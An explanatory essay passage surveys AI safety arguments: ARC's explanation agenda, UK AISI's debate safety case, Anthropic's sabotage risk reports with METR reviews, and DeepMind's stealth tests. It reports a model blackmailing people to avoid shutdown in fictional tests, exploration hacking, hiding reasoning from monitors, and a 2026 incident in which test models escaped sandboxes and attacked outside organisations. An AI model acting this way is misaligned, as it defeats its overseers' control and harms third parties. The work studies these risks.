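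Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) sets out how such explanations could make AI safer:

1. Researchers develop a formal language for explanations and an efficient way to search for them.
2. The explanations let developers estimate the probability of rare, catastrophic outputs that never appear in tests.
3. They also let developers detect when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason.
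4. Developers use these abilities to build models that stay aligned in unfamiliar situations and report what they know.

Step 2 matters because some failures are almost impossible to find by searching. For example, a model might misbehave only when a cryptographic hash of its input (a scrambled version that is hard to reverse) matches a secret 256-bit code. Testers would never find a matching input, but they could estimate the probability of a match at one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the hash as random.

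ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) uses the vault example again for step 3. Developers first find the explanation of why the predicted images show the diamond when nobody has tampered with the cameras. They then check whether the same explanation still applies on a new input. ARC called this outline "a vague hope".

Hilton's list of unsolved subproblems covers much of the chain. ARC had only an informal way to measure the quality of an explanation, and did not know how to focus the search on dangerous behaviour. It also needed every behaviour to have an explanation, which it calls the no-coincidence principle. Hilton noted that some links in his diagram are alternatives while others are all necessary, but he did not mark which, so a reader couldn't tell whether the plan could work without anomaly detection.

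A commenter objected that the whole diagram rested on heuristic explanations, with no results to justify giving them that role. They compared this to the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from simple grid-based programs. Hilton replied that he was comfortable defending only the broad claim that explanations should be mathematical. In hindsight, he thought ARC had focused too much on a more specific version of that claim.

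### Matolcsi's obstacles

David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He volunteered to write public accounts of the agenda, but never managed to present it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu. He became sceptical and left. ARC supported him in writing the three-post series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) and recommended it on its website.

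Matolcsi doubted the no-coincidence principle even for mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture concerns square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect such grids to exist for every size divisible by four, but ARC could find no simple argument for why. He wrote that ARC was therefore "sort of committed" to the conjecture either being false or having a simple explanation that everyone had missed. ARC could give the same answer to any apparent counterexample, which makes the principle very hard to refute.

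He was more worried about facts that a model picks up from its data. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did. Nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president, so any explanation of its output has to include the pairing as a brute fact. But if "the model behaves nicely when asked" is also included as a brute fact, the explanation won't reveal when a model behaves nicely only to pass tests.

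The search for explanations could also waste compute. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. An algorithm that rewards deeper explanations might then use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached any deception.

Explanations that refer to goals cause another problem. The best short explanation for food on a shop's shelves is that competent staff want to stock them. A similar explanation for the diamond appearing on camera is that a competent AI wants it to appear there. This explanation is true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the footage.

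Matolcsi also identified a condition that depends on AI companies. ARC plans to build the explanation alongside the model from the start of training, so if a company were only further training an older model, ARC might have to ask it to start from scratch.

Matolcsi put the chance of the full plan working at about 0%, and reported that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He said that, given the stakes, he would have stayed at ARC if his estimate had been any higher, so the figure is less informative than his list of obstacles. He acknowledged that ARC might have solutions he had failed to understand. But he recalled in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that, within minutes, outsiders usually asked questions he couldn't answer, such as what kind of mathematical object a heuristic argument is.

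### ARC's replies

An ARC researcher replied in a comment on the first post that the best case for the work was a more limited goal, a theory of explanations developed enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Matolcsi asked how ARC could achieve even that without dealing with brute facts. After discussing the question with others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" about any realistic use in alignment, and thought ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent.

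A longer reply came in 2026, almost certainly from Christiano, since the commenter had recently returned to ARC. He wrote that ARC had once been willing to accept even some logical facts as brute facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. It now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone and accept brute facts only about the outside world. He argued that "the model always behaves nicely" would be far too complicated to count as a brute fact. ARC also no longer plans to divide its effort between questions, because it hopes to learn a single explanation about as large as the model.

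These answers address Matolcsi's objections, but the commenter admitted that they make the agenda look "a lot more ambitious" and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi replied that he no longer followed the work closely enough to engage.

### Beating random sampling

In November 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* announced a more specific goal, to predict a network's outputs better than random sampling does. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and counting the outcomes, and it works badly for rare events. In the paper's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to estimate the catastrophe's probability. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each one's probability from a few million trials and multiply the results.

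ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some method of analysing the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. The Shallow review's entry on this agenda, *Heuristic explanations*, uses a similar standard.

Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, described its progress in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, and has launched a public contest to improve on it. Winer thinks academics could work on other types of network separately, much as the UK AI Security Institute has drawn theory problems from a safety case.

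But the algorithm beats sampling on untrained networks with random weights. Training adds structure, which ARC needs to identify and use to improve the estimates. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag". He listed anomaly detection as optional and could not "even begin to articulate" how it would work.

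Christiano returned as executive director in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the plan rests mainly on two bets. He thinks the first, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, is very likely correct. He gives the second, that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable, less than even odds. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

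If "very likely" means 90% and "less than even" means 45%, both bets would succeed about 40% of the time. An overall chance of 10% therefore implies about a 25% chance that everything else works, including handling real-world data and finishing in time. Either those conditions are a serious risk too, or Christiano puts the second bet's chance of success well below 45%.

The table compares ARC's earlier and more recent views of each link.

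| Condition | Earlier view | View in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every behaviour has an explanation | Counterexamples could block the approach (Hilton, 2024) | Very likely (Christiano) |
| Researchers can find the explanations efficiently | The main technical risk (ARC, 2022) | Less than even odds (Christiano) |
| The method copes with real-world data | An unsolved subproblem (Hilton, 2024) | A series of bounded questions that ARC has barely started on (Winer) |
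| Explanations reveal abnormal reasons for an output | Significant progress expected within six months (ARC, 2022) | On the "back burner", with no precise conjecture (Winer) |

### What the chain changed

Matolcsi's departure is the clearest change. He left because he had concluded that the conditions would not hold. But he reached that conclusion by working on the agenda and published his list only afterwards, so the list can't have prompted him to leave.

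It is harder to tell how much Matolcsi's posts influenced ARC itself. One researcher publicly changed his mind about brute facts, and the 2026 plan has new answers to several of Matolcsi's objections. But ARC said it turned towards sampling because the new goal was more concrete and more directly tied to useful applications. Matolcsi also reported that ARC was already trying to calculate the accuracy of small networks, and to check the results by sampling, during his last months there. His posts may have reinforced a change that was already under way.

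### A stopping rule without a threshold

In September 2025, ARC still stated on its website that it expected to focus on similar theoretical problems until it became "more pessimistic about tractability" or grew enough to branch out. Few research groups publish any conditions for changing focus, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether ARC had ever applied its own.

By March 2023, ARC had already branched out with a group that tested GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities. This group later became a separate organisation, METR. According to Matolcsi, it had shared an organisation with ARC's theorists only for convenience. The theorists continued their work throughout.

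There were also reasons for pessimism. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) described three difficult steps in ARC's plan: formalising explanations, finding them, and checking whether a behaviour occurs because of a particular explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third within six months. By early 2025 it had put work on a complete formal language for explanations on hold, according to Matolcsi, and by 2026 it had also given the third step low priority. ARC also paused hiring in January 2024, though possibly for unrelated reasons.

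Matolcsi reported odds of success of 10–20% in 2025 and Christiano gave about 10% in 2026, but these figures come from different people and may not refer to the same goals. They also don't settle whether ARC should stop, because the rule doesn't specify a probability at which it would do so or a date for reviewing the question. ARC drops a training method as soon as somebody can describe a plausible way for it to fail, but it has set no comparable test for the agenda as a whole.

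Christiano has since made a bet that is easier to check. He calls it "specific and falsifiable" and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6–12 months, or by about the summer of 2027. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining those in AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained models, would be a huge milestone. He also wrote that ARC was "prepared to give up" on any method that scales less well than training. Outsiders can follow progress on AlgZoo, but Christiano has not said whether failure there would lead ARC to abandon the agenda or only to try another method.

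## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketch for debate

ARC's researchers hope to explain a network so thoroughly that they can tell when it is hiding something. Debate is meant to get honest answers from an AI system without that understanding. Two systems argue about a question, a human judge picks the winner, and developers train both systems to win. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth against a capable opponent looking for flaws, so the systems learn to be honest.

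Debate is meant for questions too large for the judge to examine alone. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of one system writing a long program and another reviewing it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value. The writer defends it step by step, until the two disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

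Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors proposed debate in 2018. In May 2025, he and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025), which sets out what would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. The institute built a research agenda on the gaps in the sketch and included several of them in the call for proposals for a fund that has since awarded £27 million.

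### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

Earlier safety case sketches for AI argued either that a system was unable to cause serious harm or that outside controls would stop it. Buhl and colleagues set out to argue that a system able to cause serious harm would not do so. They describe theirs as the first detailed sketch of this kind, and the first to use a theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence.

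The sketch describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. Developers send questions to a datacentre with no outside connection, where one copy of the system works as an agent for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take a person one or two weeks. The agent sends back the equivalent of a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. A second copy gives researchers advice but cannot run code. That copy would need a similar safety argument of its own.

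The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data or hiding bugs in its code. To rule this out, the company has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company is using the system.
4. A system that makes so few mistakes cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

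Buhl and colleagues break each claim into smaller ones and attach "defeaters", statements that would undermine the argument if true. Where they have no evidence for a claim, they leave its box in the diagram blank. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument from the sketch.

### Has the system tried its best?

In game theory, two players are at an equilibrium when neither could do better by changing strategy alone. The debate game is supposed to reward honesty at its equilibrium, so the company has to show that training reached the equilibrium or came close. One obstacle is that training may be too slow to find the best strategies. Finding them is provably feasible in simpler games, which Buhl and colleagues call weak evidence.

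Another obstacle is "exploration hacking", in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might always withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Its scores would level off and training would look finished, even though a better and more honest strategy existed.

The sketch therefore requires an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the system is not passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably already playing close to its best. Buhl and colleagues offer six such ideas but admit that nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee. Their view that exploration hacking is the main way to miss the equilibrium is "mostly a hunch", and they leave the evidence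 box for that claim blank.

The safety case sketch still favours this problem over detecting scheming, because researchers can define it in terms of rewards without first agreeing on what scheming is. This is an advantage only if the rewards are right. If the judge rewards the wrong answers, a system that explores every strategy will become better at giving them.

### Does winning mean being right?

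Nobody can check a superhuman system's answers against known correct ones, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure in which a judge assesses every possible argument and counterargument. They assume that this procedure would usually reach the truth, though it would take far too much computation to run. A real debate follows only one path through the arguments, and the company has to show that the debate reaches the same answer as the full procedure.

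Both parts of this claim could fail. Some truths may be hard to defend by argument, such as an experienced researcher's sense that an idea is worth pursuing. A dishonest debater might also use the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last part would miss the change.

The safety case assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones, such as shared biases, would not. The judge in training would usually be an AI model imitating people, so the imitation has to be accurate too. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case and do not know how much systematic error would be too much.

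### When a few mistakes are acceptable

Even a well-trained system may behave differently once it is in use. Under the sketch, the company would therefore keep training it on debates about its actual work, which is called online training. This corrects mistakes only after they have happened, so it makes sense only in low-stakes settings, meaning those where the decisions the system makes between one round of retraining and the next can do little damage.

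For the research agent, that means successful sabotage has to take many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, one in 1,000 is bad on average, and faking a convincing result takes ten bad actions. If the bad actions occur at random, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent that can choose when to misbehave could act perfectly for 999 runs, make every action in the next run bad, and still average one bad action in 1,000.

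Buhl and colleagues are aware of this problem. They assume that every undetected error is as harmful as possible, and they rely on the resets to prevent the agent from spreading a plan over several runs. They also acknowledge that the agent could interfere with the resets, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model.

The sketch applies only where the low-stakes assumption holds. Buhl and colleagues write that this assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that earlier systems, used carefully, could do the research needed to make those later systems safe.

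As a list of premises, the sketch does well on most of the tests applied to the earlier cases. A reader can see which claims depend on each assumption and often what happens if it is false. For instance, if the setting is high-stakes, the last two of the four claims fail. The sketch is weaker on specifics, because it gives no values for the acceptable error rate or the number of bad actions needed for sabotage, only symbols. A company would have to supply both values before anybody could tell whether its system met the standard.

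### A flaw that nobody can find

The assumption that has changed most since May 2025 is that a dishonest debater can't win with an "obfuscated argument", which is an argument that both debaters know contains a flaw neither can find. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it emerged in her debate experiments with people.

Prime numbers provide an example. Fast tests can show that a large number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors if it is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. It divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it does not contain the factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false.

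In older versions of debate, the honest opponent must guess which claim to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and so on. After five rounds, the chance that the opponent has guessed right every time is one in 100,000, so the dishonest debater nearly always wins, even though its opponent knew from the start that the number was not prime.

### Letting the honest side be unsure

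Brown-Cohen and colleagues first posted their answer to this problem in June 2025, a month after the sketch. In prover-estimator debate, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The debate works as follows:

1. One system, the prover, answers the question. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
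3. The prover bets that the estimator's previous probability was too high or too low, and wins if the new probabilities bear this out.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and the two repeat the process, until a human judges the last claim directly.

The prover also starts with a reward that depends on how much the estimator agrees with its answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover wins from its bets.

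In the prime number example, the estimator can assign a 0% chance to the number being prime and a 10% chance to each of the ten ranges containing the factor. These probabilities are consistent, and the prover can't locate the factor either, so on average it gains nothing by betting against them. The prover also gets no starting reward, because the estimator disagreed with its answer, so it no longer benefits from lying.

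Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with a limited amount of extra computing power can always find probabilities the prover can't reliably beat. In their formula, each additional smaller claim the prover makes in a round multiplies the computing power the estimator needs by more than eight, so the protocol is practical only if the prover makes just a few claims per round.

### The new premise, and a mistake in it

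This solution makes things harder for an honest prover, because the estimator can now resist a correct argument by assigning a little doubt to many of its parts. For the protocol to work, the prover therefore needs an argument that can tolerate small doubts, a property called stability, and must have the right answer to every claim it makes along the way.

An argument is stable with parameter ρ (rho) if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. A low ρ means the argument is robust.

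Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. In the worst case, a 25% chance of error in each favourable study could therefore make the conclusion certain to be wrong, which gives a ρ of 4.

A proof with 100 steps is much more fragile, since a single wrong step ruins it. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two steps can be wrong together, the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100. This is the same "sum of doubts" that Barrett and colleagues calculated for safety cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could eventually handle mathematical claims separately, using computer-checked proofs.

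The value of ρ also affects how much training is needed. With ten claims per round and five rounds, older versions of debate need around 10⁵ (100,000) debates before the honest side can expect to catch one flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs a number roughly proportional to ρ⁵. If ρ is 4, ρ⁵ is 1,024, but if ρ is 10, it is 100,000, which is no improvement.

It is unusually clear what happens if the premise is false. When the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects even a correct one, so the system becomes less useful but no less safe. However, a company whose research agent's best work is constantly rejected may switch to a method that accepts more answers and checks them less thoroughly.

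There is little evidence on how often real research questions have stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues left this evidence box blank as well. In its research agenda, UK AISI expected most reasoning in practice to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may begin by spelling out what the question means, and a mistake there would invalidate the rest of the argument. The institute hoped that a weaker form of stability would be enough, because accidental mistakes tend to be less damaging than deliberate ones.

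The first version of the premise was also wrong. In a revised paper dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report an error in their original main theorem, caused by their definition of stability. The original definition limited changes in the probability of each claim given the others, whereas the corrected one limits changes in the probability of each claim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, theoretical computer scientists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

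Anyone who relied on the sketch between June 2025 and the correction therefore relied on a theorem with a faulty proof. But because the premise had an exact definition, specialists could find and repair the fault, which they could not have done with a statement such as "debate should favour honesty".

### From gaps to a research agenda

The institute published its alignment team's agenda in the same month as the sketch. The team planned to break promising approaches to alignment into safety case sketches, leave the unsolved parts open, then find and fund experts to solve them. It expected many of the gaps to be well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science, so people could work on them in parallel without understanding the whole case. Safety engineers have objected to this use of safety cases, for example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

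One of the team's examples is "eliciting bad contexts", the problem of finding situations in which a model would behave badly. Solving it would help detect exploration hacking. Interpretability researchers can work on this problem without explaining the whole network, while debate researchers can assume that somebody will solve it.

The agenda includes experiments as well as theory. The team wanted researchers to deliberately train models to exploration hack and then try to prevent that behaviour. It also suggested testing stability by making small changes during a debate and seeing how much they affected the result.

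The team wrote in the agenda that its problems were "not novel to the safety case sketch", which had instead clarified exactly what needed solving and which assumptions were available. A commenter who did not expect debate to succeed was glad the problems would be useful anyway, and thought people could reach similar ones from other approaches. This makes the list a safer investment for a funder, but it also means the institute might have found many of the same problems without the sketch.

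### £27 million for 60 projects

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025), an international fund for alignment research that began with over £15 million. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, and another British agency was already spending £59 million on a single safety programme.

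The fund's call for proposals contains direct links to the sketch. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, one of several lists of problems for applicants, cites the sketch or prover-estimator debate for the first three problems in the table. The fourth has no such citation, but the same idea appears in the sketch:

| What the sketch needs | Problem in the call |
|---|---|
| Training reaches an equilibrium | Can learning theory detect whether a model has settled into a merely local optimum? |
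| The error rate stays low in use | Can developers maintain the same error rate after deployment? |
| The remaining errors do little harm | Can developers restrict what a system is able to do when it errs? |
| The setting is low-stakes | Can developers apply similar training to proposed actions, before the system carries them out? |

The same page includes the questions of why certain batch sizes work better than others in training and whether neural networks have critical periods like those in animal brains. Most of the research problems listed there have no particular connection to debate. Part of the call came from the sketch, but applicants could get funding for work unrelated to the sketch's assumptions.

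UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and scheduled four weeks before the final decisions to help those applicants "sharpen their theory of change", along with their plans and budgets. These theories of change were therefore ex ante, at least for the funder, and a weak one could have led it to reject an applicant. The announcement does not explain why 41 of the shortlisted proposals were not funded.

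In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced awards of £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The government expected a second round, but by August 2026 the institute thought a similar programme was unlikely that year.

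The institute described three of the 60 projects when it announced the awards, and did not link any of them to an assumption in the sketch:

- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that makes it easier to predict which solution a model will settle on. This is the closest match, because the sketch needs training to settle on the right equilibrium, but the description does not mention debate.
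- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This resembles debate, but LawZero's project has its own theory of how to make AI safe.
- Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

From these descriptions, only the Stanford grant can be traced to a listed assumption, and only loosely. Three projects are too few to show what the other 57 are doing, and the institute may well have chosen these three for variety.

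It is also early to judge the results. The grants were less than eight months old at the start of October 2026, and the institute's pages on the fund list awards rather than findings. The clearest progress on a listed assumption so far is the corrected theorem, which does not appear to have come from the fund. The paper acknowledges financial support from Coefficient Giving and an American government programme for two of the three researchers who fixed the error.

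### Choosing the work or dividing it up

Buhl and colleagues already favoured debate when they listed its assumptions. Irving had worked on the method since 2018, and in 2024 he published an earlier protocol with two of the researchers who later developed prover-estimator debate. Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch with this newer protocol already in mind. If they had first listed and compared the assumptions behind several approaches, they might have used the list to choose one.

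There is better evidence that the institute used the list to divide up the work. Buhl and colleagues write that the sketch clarified their thinking, gave them ideas for research and formed the basis of the alignment section of the institute's agenda. The problems in the funding call match particular claims in the sketch, sometimes down to the symbol for the error rate, which suggests that the funder first worked out where each answer would fit.

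In a comment under the agenda, Irving wrote that the exercise had also made him think exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than he had believed. He found this encouraging, because the problem might be tractable. Like Albanie's account of Google DeepMind's assumptions, this is one researcher's report soon after the event, but Irving says which assumption he revised and in which direction.

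Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the institute for family reasons and would start a non-profit. He founded Resolution in 2026 with Jacob Pfau, who also co-wrote the sketch, and others from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus. Timaeus is a research group that studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn. Debate is now one of several bets, and the founders write that it would be "useless" if practical training could not reach the safe equilibria.

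That is the premise behind the first of the sketch's four claims, and the sketch had named singular learning theory as a possible way to support it. The founders say their experience working together was a key reason for joining forces, so the gap in the argument may have influenced whom the debate researchers chose to work with. But Buhl and colleagues already cited work by Timaeus's researchers in the sketch, which suggests some of the interest came before the list.

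## Developers' own risk reports and the premises they state

The debate sketch describes an imaginary company using a system that nobody has built. In October 2025, Anthropic published a similar kind of argument about a model already in use, Claude Opus 4, in its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic judged that the report also covered the next version, Opus 4.1, which was in use too. A commentator on the forum LessWrong wrote in *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* that this was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

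Bowman (2025), the safety case's lead author, writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months and required information from hundreds of people. He found that a real deployment imposed constraints that had not come up in hypothetical exercises.

### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

By sabotage risk, Anthropic means the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". The argument depends on three claims:

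1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

Some of the evidence for the second claim comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 could write out its reasoning first, it always mentioned the side task, which made it easy to catch.

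For the third claim, Anthropic ran an alignment audit that used more than a dozen methods and hundreds of hours of human testing. The auditors found no coherent hidden goals. But in extreme fictional scenarios, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people who were about to shut it down, so Anthropic claims only that the model lacks *consistent* dangerous goals. The auditors made no significant use of mechanistic interpretability, which supports Potts's view that developers still learn most about a model's risks from its behaviour.

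Together, the three claims imply that even fairly weak monitoring can be enough to detect a sabotage plan. Suppose the monitors have an independent 5% chance of catching each act of sabotage. If a plan takes 60 such acts, the chance that they miss all of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. But if a plan takes only one act, the chance that they miss it is 95%.

Anthropic rated nine pathways to catastrophe by how many misaligned actions each would take and how difficult those actions would be. It was least able to rule out the model leaking the company's confidential information, since a single simple action could be enough, but it thought a leak would contribute far less to a catastrophe than more direct sabotage.

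Anthropic was "reasonably confident" in its overall conclusion but gave no probability, because it did not think it understood the pathways well enough to agree on one.

### Thirteen load-bearing claims

Anthropic also listed 13 "load-bearing" claims and gave an example of what could undermine each. These are five of them:

| Load-bearing claim | What could undermine it |
|---|---|
| Many forms of monitoring show what the model is doing | Fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see its behaviour in a setting where one of the pathways applies |
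| Tests can detect abilities, such as deception, that would defeat the audit | A new method halves Opus 4's failure rate on any of the sabotage tests |
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | A model does nearly all the important work in one area and no expert routinely checks it closely |
| Ordinary security makes it difficult for a model to copy its weights out of the company | A model that is not much more capable manages it |
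| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one covered |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Several of these conditions include a number, and an insider could check most of them. The list is better in both respects than Google DeepMind's five assumptions about AGI.

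Anthropic applied the conditions to its newer models. It found that Opus 4.1 met them but that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, because both were better at recognising tests and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable. If a model fails the conditions, the argument doesn't cover it without revision, but the model isn't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic had already released both models by then, so the finding did not affect their release.

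That was partly by design. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risk as models improve. No decision about Opus 4 formally depended on the exercise.

The exercise still produced a list of projects to help Anthropic set its internal priorities. For example, the company estimated that automatically monitoring most internal use, with the power to stop a model mid-task, could cut the risk more than tenfold.

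### What METR's questions uncovered

Anthropic gave drafts to METR, the testing organisation that grew out of ARC. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk from both models was low. It accepts the claim about unreliability but only "mostly" agrees with the other two.

METR thought Anthropic had shown little about simple reasoning, such as recognising a test. If a model can do this without writing anything down, the monitoring and the audit both provide less assurance than Anthropic claimed. METR still accepted the conclusion because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. The conclusion therefore depends more on the first claim, which becomes harder to defend as models become more capable.

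An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic revised the report in response, so the final version of the review lists nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new.

METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. The most consequential was that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. If training had done so, the model might have learned to leave such intentions out, and their absence would be weaker evidence that the model had none.

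When METR, an outside organization, wrote down this premise and asked whether it was true, Anthropic first replied that the amount of this pressure had been negligible. METR asked for details, and Anthropic investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the report, attributed the mistake to "internal miscommunications", and wrote that working with METR had helped speed up changes to its practices.

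OpenAI has since reported a similar lapse. It aims to keep the systems that grade a model's work from grading its written reasoning, but they did so in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Both companies had been wrong about their own training, which they could check more easily than almost anything else in a safety argument.

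METR's checks had limits. It had managed to interview only one employee to verify Anthropic's answers, and could not publish those answers. Anthropic also read the review before publication, though METR reports that this led to no changes.

### Arguing only from inability

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a simpler argument. They describe five tests of whether a model can reason about getting around oversight and eleven of whether it understands itself and its situation. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming in real use. None of the leading models they tested showed concerning levels of either ability.

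This is an inability argument, so it requires no premise about the model's goals. It does require that successful scheming depends on these abilities and that the testers got the model's best performance. Anthropic admitted that it was not highly confident of the second premise in its own sabotage tests.

An inability argument also stops working once a model passes the tests. This applies equally to other researchers' template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Developers who want to keep using more capable models will eventually need a different kind of argument.

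Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 begins with what past models and training methods would lead one to expect, then turns to the alignment assessment, and finally considers whether the model could have undermined that assessment. Limited reliability on complex tasks, which was the first claim in Anthropic's 2025 argument, is now one of the supports for this last step.

### Risk reports become routine

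Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made Risk Reports a central part of the policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic therefore made the reports routine while weakening the rule that could have required a pause after a bad report.

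Outside review became easier to follow. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of the Opus 4.6 report and a revised version from March, and published both reviews with an account of how they differed. METR said Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development was very low. METR again published two reviews of that section and recommended the review of the original text, so readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic made its corrections.

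METR also began to assess several companies together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers risks from developers' internal use of AI, and the companies had no right to approve what METR published in it. METR cautions that it did not design this pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Test environments that were not sealed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated copies of the models had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured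 evaluations dating back to April.

Both companies had relied on the premise that a model under test could not affect anything outside the test. None of Anthropic's 13 load-bearing claims covers this premise. Two claims about ordinary security making it difficult for a model to plant a backdoor or remove its weights come close, but both concern Anthropic's own systems. The nine pathways also do not include a break-in at another organisation during a routine test.

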